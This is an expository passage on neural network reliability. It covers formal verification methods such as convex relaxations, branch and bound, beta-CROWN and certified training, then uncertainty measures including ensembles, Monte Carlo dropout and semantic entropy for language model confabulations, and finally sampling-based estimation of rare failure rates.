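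Salman and colleagues proved that every network has a limit of this kind, and that it applies to a large class of verifiers, including interval methods, CROWN and DeepPoly. Some verifiers in the class solve the dual problem by attaching a multiplier to each constraint and searching for the multipliers that give the tightest bound. The same limit applies to these verifiers, even if they start from the exact ReLUs instead of the triangles.

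To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best limits that the class allows. They had to solve a separate linear program for each hidden unit, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One network was a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on adversarial examples. They bounded the share of test images it could misclassify if every pixel could change by up to 0.1. An attack caused errors on 15.9% of the images. A mixed-integer solver, given an hour for each problem, proved that at most 34.4% could be misclassified, while the best possible triangle relaxation gave an upper limit of 61.6%.

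Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the mixed-integer result is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the relaxation failed on at least 27% of the images even though the network was robust on them. The fast method that Salman and colleagues used for comparison reached 71.3%, 37 percentage points above the mixed-integer limit. The barrier accounts for about 27 of these points and the fast method's shortcuts for about 10.

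One way to overcome the barrier is to enclose several ReLUs together. Both ReLUs in N depend on the same x, and the possible combinations of x, h₁ and h₂ form a line with corners at x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. At these corners y is 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The smallest convex set around the line contains only weighted averages of the corners, so y is at most 0.5 everywhere in the set, which proves the property. Finding such a set takes a very large amount of computation when there are many ReLUs, so practical multi-neuron methods enclose them in small groups.

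*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time, by enclosing the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Take h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle depends only on the sum, and at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 it allows h to be as large as 0.5. If the verifier considers the two inputs separately, it can use the tighter limits h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂, and the second gives the correct value, h = 0. This doesn't help with N, where each ReLU has only one input.

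Narrower bounds on the hidden units can also improve relaxations. In *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari (2026) narrows them with statistical estimates from samples. The resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability, so such a verifier is not strictly sound.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also get past the barrier by dividing the problem, since a ReLU that is fixed as on or off needs no triangle. Suppose it splits N on the first ReLU:

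- **First ReLU off.** Then x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, so y = −h₂. With slope α = 0, the lower line is h₂ ≥ 0, and therefore y ≤ 0.
- **First ReLU on.** Then x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, so y = x − h₂. With slope α = 1, the lower line is h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, and therefore y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 0.5 and the property holds. The limit is exact because N(0.5) = 0.5. The second ReLU is still unstable when the first is on, but the verifier can now use a different slope for each case, which is enough to prove the limit.

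Branch and bound repeats this procedure until it has decided every case. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the property takes roughly the form f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in X, so for N, f(x) = 0.6 − N(x).

1. Compute a lower limit on f over the whole of X. If it is at least 0, return a proof. Otherwise, put X on a list of open cases.
2. Take a batch of n cases from the list, and choose an unstable ReLU in each.
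3. Split each case into two, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
4. Compute lower limits on f for all 2n new cases at once.
5. For each new case, run the network on the input at which the linear bound is smallest. If f is negative there, return that input as a counterexample.
6. Discard every case whose lower limit is at least 0, and return the others to the list.
7. If the list is empty, return a proof. If time or memory has run out, return "unknown". Otherwise, go back to step 2.

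A network with n unstable ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ cases, but a good limit can settle a case without further splits. The number of cases depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier chooses in step 2. If it splits N on the second ReLU instead of the first, the best limit is 0.75 in both cases, so it must split both again. Branching rules therefore estimate how much each possible split would improve the limit. For networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, some verifiers split the input range instead of the ReLU states.

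### Split constraints with multipliers

Splitting on the second ReLU also shows a weakness of plain linear bounds. When that ReLU is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, so the limit on y should be 0.75. But the backward calculation gives a limit of 1, because it takes the largest value over the original range of x, which goes up to 1. With a single input, the verifier could shorten the range of x. But in a deep network, a split restricts a weighted sum inside the network, which seldom translates into a limit on one input. A linear-programming solver can handle the restriction directly, but it is slow.

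β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the restriction to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In this case 0.5 − x is never negative, so adding a multiple of it to an upper bound leaves a valid upper bound:

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 + β(0.5 − x).

With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the limit is 0.75. In general, the backward calculation gains one term:

A(i − 1) = (A(i) · D(i) + β(i) · S(i)) · W(i).

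β(i) holds the multipliers for layer i. S(i) is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each ReLU that the verifier has split to on, +1 for each that it has split to off, and 0 for the others. The entries of D(i) for the split ReLUs become 1 and 0 respectively. As with the slopes, any permitted values give a sound result, and gradient ascent improves both together. Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the limit that a linear-programming solver would find, provided the limits on the hidden units are the same. β-CROWN can also adjust those limits during the search, and may then do better than the solver.

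The multipliers are necessary for completeness. Suppose the verifier has split both ReLUs of N, and the first is on and the second off. Then y = x for x between 0 and 0.5. N is linear here and no triangle remains, but a calculation without multipliers gives an upper bound of 1. With β = 1 for the restriction x ≤ 0.5, the upper bound becomes 0.5.

Multipliers also reveal impossible cases. If the first ReLU is off and the second is on, then y = 0.5 − x, where x must be at most 0 and at least 0.5. Without multipliers the limit is 1.5, so the verifier cannot dismiss the case, although no input belongs to it. With a multiplier of t on the restriction −x ≥ 0 and t + 1 on x − 0.5 ≥ 0, the bound becomes

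y ≤ 0.5 − x − tx + (t + 1)(x − 0.5) = −0.5t.

This holds for any t ≥ 0, so the limit falls indefinitely as t grows, which can happen only if the case is empty.

### What batches and cuts add

The backward calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can perform for many cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines slope optimisation with split multipliers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that its underlying software library can process up to hundreds of thousands of open cases in one pass.

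Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with a verifier that used the same branching rule but computed its bounds with a linear-programming solver. Each verifier had an hour to check each of 100 robustness properties of a network that classifies small photographs. The solver-based verifier examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per property, took 226 seconds on average and ran out of time on 6%. Some of the advantage came from hardware, since the older, solver-based verifier ran on ordinary processors. With a better branching rule, β-CROWN needed about 208,000 cases and 118 seconds.

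To save time, Wang and colleagues updated only the split unit's limits after each split, instead of recomputing the limits on all hidden units. This made the limits looser in each case but let the verifier examine many more cases, which was worthwhile on most of their networks.

Splitting also compares well with multi-neuron relaxations. On one digit classifier, CROWN proved 15.8% of 1,000 images robust. PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, proved 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds per image, while β-CROWN, which uses splitting, proved 72.7% in an average of 7 seconds. An attack showed that no sound verifier could exceed 73.2%.

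Cutting planes, or cuts, are extra linear constraints that hold for every real input but exclude some of the combinations that the triangles allow. For N, h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5 is such a cut, and it lowers the limit from 0.75 to 0.5 without any split. Useful cuts are hard to find without already knowing the answer. BICCOS, a recent method, derives them from combinations of ReLU states that the search has ruled out. Once the verifier has established that the second ReLU of N is never on while the first is off, it can add the constraint a₂ ≤ a₁, where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". In a large network, one such constraint can rule out the same combination in many other branches. It doesn't lower the limit for N, however, because the combination that gives 0.75 satisfies a₂ ≤ a₁.

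The current version of α,β-CROWN uses all of these techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list slope optimisation, split multipliers and two methods for cuts among the components of the verifier, which won that year's contest. It also extends branch and bound from ReLUs to other non-linear functions. For smaller networks, it computes tight bounds with α-CROWN and passes them to a mixed-integer solver, so the newest tools combine bounding with the older constraint-solving approach.

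### Training a network to have tight bounds

The tightness of a bound depends on a network's weights as well as on the function that it computes. The following network gives the same output as N for every x:

N′(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

When x lies between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting it from 0.5 gives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does the output. Plain intervals therefore give the exact limit of 0.5 for N′, although they gave a limit of 1 for N.

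Certified training is a way to find weights of this kind. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. Certified training instead reduces an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to each example could cause. With interval bounds, the program surrounds a training image with a box of permitted changes and propagates the box through the network to get lower and upper limits on the score for each class. It then computes the loss from the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the other classes. Since the limits are simple functions of the weights, the usual training methods can reduce this loss.

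Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks with interval bounds, the loosest available. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, they found that with a suitable loss and a carefully tuned training schedule, the weights adapt until the bounds are tight. Their method was fast and stable, and it produced networks with higher certified accuracy than more sophisticated methods, which often led to difficult optimisation problems. Salman and colleagues accept that their barrier need not prevent progress in training, because a method may produce networks on which even a simple relaxation works well.

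Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. When Salman and colleagues trained the digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units normally, it misclassified 2.05% of unaltered test images. After certified training with a dual relaxation, for pixel changes of up to 0.1, it misclassified 4.09%. Much of this increase may come from training for robustness, since training on adversarial examples, which provides no proof, raised the error to 3.33%. With certified training, the error on unaltered images rose to 15.7% for changes of up to 0.2 and 39.2% for changes of up to 0.3.

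In return, the network became much easier to verify. For changes of up to 0.1, the best triangle relaxation proved that the certified network was wrong on at most 17.2% of images, against 61.6% for the network trained on adversarial examples. The mixed-integer solver also finished within its time limit on the certified networks and found an exact figure of 14.5%.

These networks are small and the training method dates from 2018, so the numbers do not measure the drawbacks of certified training today. Newer methods try to reduce these drawbacks by combining certified training with training on adversarial examples, and Singh and colleagues describe several. All these methods make a proof more likely to succeed, but a verifier still has to check each new input. It can use a more precise method for this than the one used in training.

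## Measuring how answers vary between models and runs

Measuring how much answers vary doesn't require a specification, which a verifier needs before it can start. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. For example, no formula separates true answers to medical questions from false ones.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, want a method that works on new questions, including ones whose answers humans may not know. Their detector needs no labelled examples or prior knowledge of the task. The measurement takes a multiple of the compute needed for one run, so the size of the network matters little. It can also continue while the network is in use. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes uncertain cases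 to a person.

A monitor of this kind needs to assess only the inputs that arrive. Suppose an engineer trains two networks on the same 201 inputs as before and gets N and M, which differ only on the spike. A program that compares them will raise an alarm when an input near the top of the spike arrives, even if nobody has looked for such an input. The program can't show beforehand whether one exists, because that would take a proved limit on how much the networks' outputs can differ. It also raises no alarm if both networks have the same spike.

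The method assumes that training data constrain a network most strongly near the training inputs. Elsewhere, networks that fit the data equally well can behave differently, so disagreement between them suggests that the data do not determine the answer. Interpolation stability concerns one network's outputs at neighbouring inputs. Disagreement is only indirect evidence that it is poor, because two networks can each vary smoothly and still disagree.

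### The entropy of a single output

The natural baseline is a number that varies nothing. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how widely they are spread:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K).

Predictive entropy is measured in bits. Two classes at 50% each give 1 bit, a 99% to 1% split gives 0.08 bits, and K equally likely classes give log₂ K bits. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already produced the probabilities. An engineer can choose a threshold and distrust every answer whose entropy exceeds it.

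Gal and Ghahramani warn against reading these probabilities as the network's confidence, because a network can output a probability close to 1 far from any training data. Suppose a classifier was trained on inputs between −2 and 2 and computes the probability of class 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 10 the probability is 0.999999998 and the entropy is nearly zero, because the classifier extends the line 2x into a region where it has no data. Another network might fit the same data with a line that bends after x = 2, so comparing the two networks at x = 10 could reveal that the data don't determine the answer there.

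### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple procedure:

1. Train M networks on the full training set, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order. They recommend M = 5.
2. Run all M networks on the new input.
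3. Average their probabilities: p(y | x) = (1/M) · (p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)).
4. Compute the entropy of the average, or a measure of how far the members are from it.

They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make ensemble members differ. This made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

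If the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the variance of the ensemble is

average of σ² + average of μ² − (average of μ)².

The last two terms together are the variance of the members' means. If two members predict 0.5 and 0.8, each with a variance of 0.01, their disagreement adds 0.0225, so the total variance is 0.0325.

An ensemble of M networks takes M times the training, memory and computation of one, though the members can train and run in parallel. Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

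They also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no answer could be right. The entropy of the predictions on the letters rose as the ensemble grew, as one would hope. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### Total uncertainty and disagreement

The entropy of the averaged probabilities does not reveal why they are spread out. Consider ensembles of two members that have to choose between two classes:

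| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The total is the same in every row. In the top row both members regard the outcome as a coin toss, while in the bottom row they are certain of opposite answers. The following identity separates the two situations:

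H(average of the pₘ) = average of the H(pₘ) + I.

The last term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, meaning how much we would learn about the answer by finding out which member to believe. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from the ensemble,

I = (1/M) · Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) · log₂(pₘ(k) / p(k)),

where p is the averaged distribution. In the bottom row each member gives probability 1 to a class that the ensemble puts at 0.5, so each contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the average is 1 bit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the sum over members instead of the average, which ranks inputs in the same order.

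*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used mutual information to choose which examples to label next, favouring inputs on which plausible models disagree most. Many researchers now use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. They use the average entropy of the individual models' predictions to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself and which more data can't reduce. The distinction could help an engineer decide whether to respond to an alarm by collecting more data.

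Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the identity but dispute this reading of its terms. If a learner knows nothing about a two-class problem and regards every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, one would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible. But the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for two members that are certain of opposite answers. The average member entropy is also only the ensemble's current estimate of the true randomness, and it can be too high or too low. Because training takes so much computation, most ensembles also have only five to ten members, which can miss less common but plausible models.

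*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) interprets mutual information as an estimate of how much the predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited new data. In the paper's experiments, mutual information was often a worse estimate of this reduction than the total entropy, but it was more useful for choosing which data to collect. It seems safest to treat mutual information as a score for disagreement and judge it by how well it works for a given purpose.

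### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any of them. Engineers usually switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same input through the network T times, each time with a new random mask that determines which units are zero, and compute

mean ≈ (1/T) · Σₜ yₜ
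variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) · Σₜ yₜ² − mean².

The constant 1/τ represents noise in the data. It depends on the training settings and the number of examples but not on the input, so it doesn't affect which inputs look most uncertain. For a classifier, each mask can count as one member of an ensemble, and the entropy formulas apply as before. The justification comes from Bayesian inference, which gives every possible set of weights a probability given the data instead of picking one set. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout approximates this for a certain type of statistical model.

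In one experiment, networks trained on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, had to predict values far beyond the training period. With dropout switched off, the network confidently predicted an absurd value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd, but its variance was large enough to warn a user.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout, and it stores only one set of weights. It needs T runs for each input, which multiplies the computation by T, but the runs can happen in parallel, so the answer need not take longer. ISO/IEC, whose draft standard on statistical methods lists both Shannon entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, suggest reducing the computation by using fewer runs or applying dropout to only some layers.

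Dropout masks vary the network's internal computation, so the variance they produce can differ from the instability an engineer cares about. It can be very large where the output is steady and ordinary where the output is not. For example, suppose each hidden unit of M stays on with probability 0.9. At x = 0.8 the output is an ordinary 0.5, but the three terms that form the spike are 29.7, −58.8 and 29.1. They cancel only if all three are present, so the standard deviation over the masks is about 22. At the top of the spike, where M breaks its limit, the standard deviation is only about 0.24, slightly more than the 0.22 for N at the same input. The example is somewhat unfair to the method, because M was not trained with dropout, and such training would discourage weights that have to cancel so exactly.

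Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with ensembles on the digits and letters. Monte Carlo dropout was highly confident about some of the letters, and its accuracy was low even among its most confident answers. Ensembles did much better. The networks were small and the comparison is about ten years old, but the result is plausible because all the dropout masks share one set of weights, while ensemble members train independently.

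### Semantic entropy

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore produce different answers without a second model or a dropout mask. Farquhar and colleagues use this variation to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. When they asked a model, with identical instructions each time, for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

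Entropy over the exact wording would be misleading here. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so a model that is sure of the answer can still have high entropy. Semantic entropy counts meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. Another language model judges this, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments.
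3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the sums so that they total 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups C₁, C₂, …: SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) · log P(Cᵢ).

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They say this often works but has little theoretical justification.

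Some companies do not reveal token probabilities. For their models, a discrete version uses the share of answers in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 1.16 bits.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if each had a different meaning. Counting exact wordings instead of meanings would also give 3.32 bits whenever all ten wordings differ. Some software uses natural logarithms, which give 0.80 nats instead of 1.16 bits, so a threshold has to be stated with its unit.

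The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998, while others gave 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in different groups, which caused a false alarm.

Ten samples can also miss a meaning. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it, and five samples have a 59% chance. An entropy of 0 is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. *SENECA* (2026) addresses this by estimating the total probability of the meanings the sample missed.

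### How to score a detector

Researchers usually test such a metric as a detector of wrong answers. The most common score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs. If F is the set of wrong answers, C the set of correct ones and u the uncertainty, then

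AUROC = (number of pairs with i in F, j in C and uᵢ > uⱼ) / (|F| · |C|).

Suppose that two wrong answers have entropies of 1.2 and 0.5, and three correct answers have 0.9, 0 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Standard software counts each tied pair as half. Ties are common with discrete semantic entropy, which can take only seven values when there are five samples.

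Rejection accuracy is the model's accuracy on the questions that remain after the system refuses to answer the most uncertain ones, so it shows what a user would gain from the refusals. In the example, accuracy is 60% if the system answers everything and 75% if it refuses the most uncertain question. It drops to 67% after two refusals, because the second removes a correct answer, and reaches 100% after three. Farquhar and colleagues summarise these results with the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). The AURAC also rises with the model's own accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing detectors on one model than to comparing models.

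All of these scores compare uncertainty with correctness, not with instability. A model can repeat the same wrong answer every time, and sampling won't expose that error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their AUROC as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations in particular.

Small differences between scores may be due to chance. *SENECA* reports each AUROC with a 95% confidence interval. With 200 wrong and 200 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.79 is uncertain by roughly 0.04 either way.

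### What the 2024 study found

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. To make the questions harder, they withheld the passages that contain the answers. For each question they sampled one extra answer at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most likely tokens, and checked whether it was correct.

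Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. A method that showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal states to predict errors scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

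A paragraph makes many claims, so the procedure needs an extra step for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model generated questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This method also did better than asking the model whether the claim was true, although one version of that alternative did slightly better once the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

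### Newer models and cheaper variants

Later tests have been less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and the same correctness labels for every detector. The AUROCs for question answering were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
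| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 | 0.666 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.587 | 0.672 | 0.729 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were. It beat semantic entropy on all four models, even though it doesn't compare different answers. On mathematics, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

Differences between this test and the original may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and their question-answering average includes multiple-choice questions. Results also vary widely on models from the 2024 study, so the model is not the only factor. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) repeated the original method on Falcon 7B and found AUROCs from 0.665 on general-knowledge questions to 0.831 on life sciences. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROCs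 of 0.48 to 0.59 on four tasks for LLaMA 2 13B, which is close to guessing.

Whether sampling a model's answers works better than asking for its confidence seems to depend heavily on the kind of question. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models with 20 samples per question and reported the best of three sampling methods, one of which was semantic entropy. On multiple-choice science questions, the best method scored 0.653 for the largest model, while asking the model how likely it was to be right scored 0.895. On short factual questions, sampling did better, scoring 0.769 against 0.632 for asking. One likely reason for the low multiple-choice score is that a capable model picks the same option nearly every time, which leaves the entropy at zero for both right and wrong answers.

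Sampling also did well on models that process images as well as text. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods based on the meanings of sampled answers had the highest AUROCs, well ahead of methods that use token probabilities. It reports that semantic entropy takes 11 times as much computation as a single answer when it uses ten samples, and 6 times as much when it uses five.

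Some variants of semantic entropy use less computation by simplifying how answers are grouped or by avoiding repeated sampling. If all ten answers differ, the original method compares 45 pairs in both directions, which takes 90 judgements by a language model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* replaces these judgements with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. Semantic entropy probes, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kossen and colleagues (2024), avoid repeated sampling. A probe is a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal states while it writes a single answer. This requires access to those states and a separately trained probe for each model.

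In tests by Li and colleagues, the probes scored higher than semantic entropy on three of the four models, which is odd because the probes only approximate it. Perhaps a probe averages out some of the noise in five-sample estimates because it learns from many questions. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

### Choosing the threshold

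An AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working alarm needs a single threshold. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues let the user choose it. They plot the accuracy of the answers whose confidence is above each threshold, so a user who needs a certain accuracy can read off the threshold that achieves it. When confidence is below that threshold, the system can hand the input to a person or to a simpler model.

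Interpreting an uncertainty score takes labelled data, which weakens the claim that measurement can do without them. An entropy of 1.16 bits, for example, doesn't show how likely an answer is to be wrong until someone has checked how often such answers are wrong. Mbacke and colleagues argue that developers need a labelled dataset before deployment anyway, at least to test their detector, and may as well use it to improve the detector. They trained simple classifiers on the uncertainty scores and the model's record on the 20 most similar labelled questions. For the largest GPT-4.1 model, the AUROC rose to between 0.77 and 0.91, depending on the dataset. The classifiers also output a probability that the answer is right, which can be checked for calibration. On the short factual questions, the average gap between this probability and the observed frequency of right answers was 0.04, compared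 with 0.33 for the model's stated confidence.

Farquhar and colleagues would object that a trained detector assumes future questions resemble the labelled ones, and their own trained baseline got worse when the questions changed. Mbacke and colleagues accept that each of their classifiers is specific to one dataset. But a threshold is also fitted to data, so an unsupervised score reduces this problem without removing it. If the questions change, entropy may still rank the answers well while the old threshold misses too many errors or flags too many correct answers.

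The model's error rate affects how useful a detector is, even if the detector itself works as before. Suppose a threshold catches 70% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of correct ones, which is realistic for an AUROC of about 0.8. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the system flags 300 answers, of which 140 are wrong. The remaining answers are 91% accurate, compared with 80% for the full set. If only 50 are wrong, the system flags 225 answers, of which 35 are wrong. More than five in six alarms are then false, and the people checking them may stop paying attention.

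The draft ISO/IEC standard requires the organisation that assesses the system to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing knowledge, and to document its reasons. During operation, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher. Where safety depends on handing control to an operator, the assessment can also measure how reliably the detector recognises inputs from outside the intended domain.

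## Estimating how often input changes alter the output

An engineer can keep the network fixed, change the input at random and count how often the answer changes. Each trial is one ordinary run of the network, so this works on networks of any size. Ensembles and repeated runs instead keep the input fixed and vary the network or its random choices.

### What plain sampling can establish

Suppose an engineer tries 10,000 random perturbations of an input and none of them causes a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. After n trials without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials.

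If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact limits. For x failures in n trials and a confidence of 1 − α, the upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have that probability. With no failures, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or 3.7 in 10,000 in the example. This is slightly higher than before because a two-sided interval allows an error probability of only α/2 on each side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to language models.

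A network with a low failure rate can still have a counterexample. M, the network with the spike, breaks its limit of 0.6 on 1/1,500 of its input range, so 10,000 uniform samples would almost certainly find the fault. If the spike were 100 times narrower, the samples would miss it about 94% of the time. The statement that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 would still be true, because the rate would then be 1 in 150,000.

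The failure rate also depends on the distribution from which the engineer draws the inputs, so a rate reported without that distribution means very little. For M, the rate is 1 in 1,500 over the whole range, 1 in 15 for uniform changes of up to 0.01 around x = 0.7, and zero for changes of up to 0.1 around x = 0.5.

### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that for most applications it is unrealistic to expect a network to have no counterexamples. A single counterexample from a verifier doesn't show whether failures are common or extremely rare. They therefore estimate the probability of a failure under a chosen input distribution, using a rare-event simulation method.

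The method needs a score s(x) that is zero or more when x violates the property. For the limit of 0.6 on M, s(x) = M(x) − 0.6. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output among the other classes minus the output for the original class. A rare failure then becomes a chain of more common events:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level before 0).

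With the settings that Webb and colleagues used in their main test, the procedure is:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, or at zero if that is lower.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs that reach the level.
4. Discard the other inputs, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
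5. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting every step that would take it below the level. The acceptance rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies spread out according to the original distribution, restricted to inputs above the level.
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero. If the running estimate drops below a preset minimum, stop and return zero.

Estimating a failure rate of one in a trillion takes about 12 levels and 120 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 100 trillion runs to produce a hundred such failures.

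Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that, of 500 properties of the network, 172 had counterexamples and 328 had none. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs found no counterexample for eight of the 172, while splitting found one for each. Both methods correctly returned zero for the 328. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where its estimates agreed with plain sampling.

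The estimates can also show changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. During training, failures also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they became more common after about 20 passes through the data.

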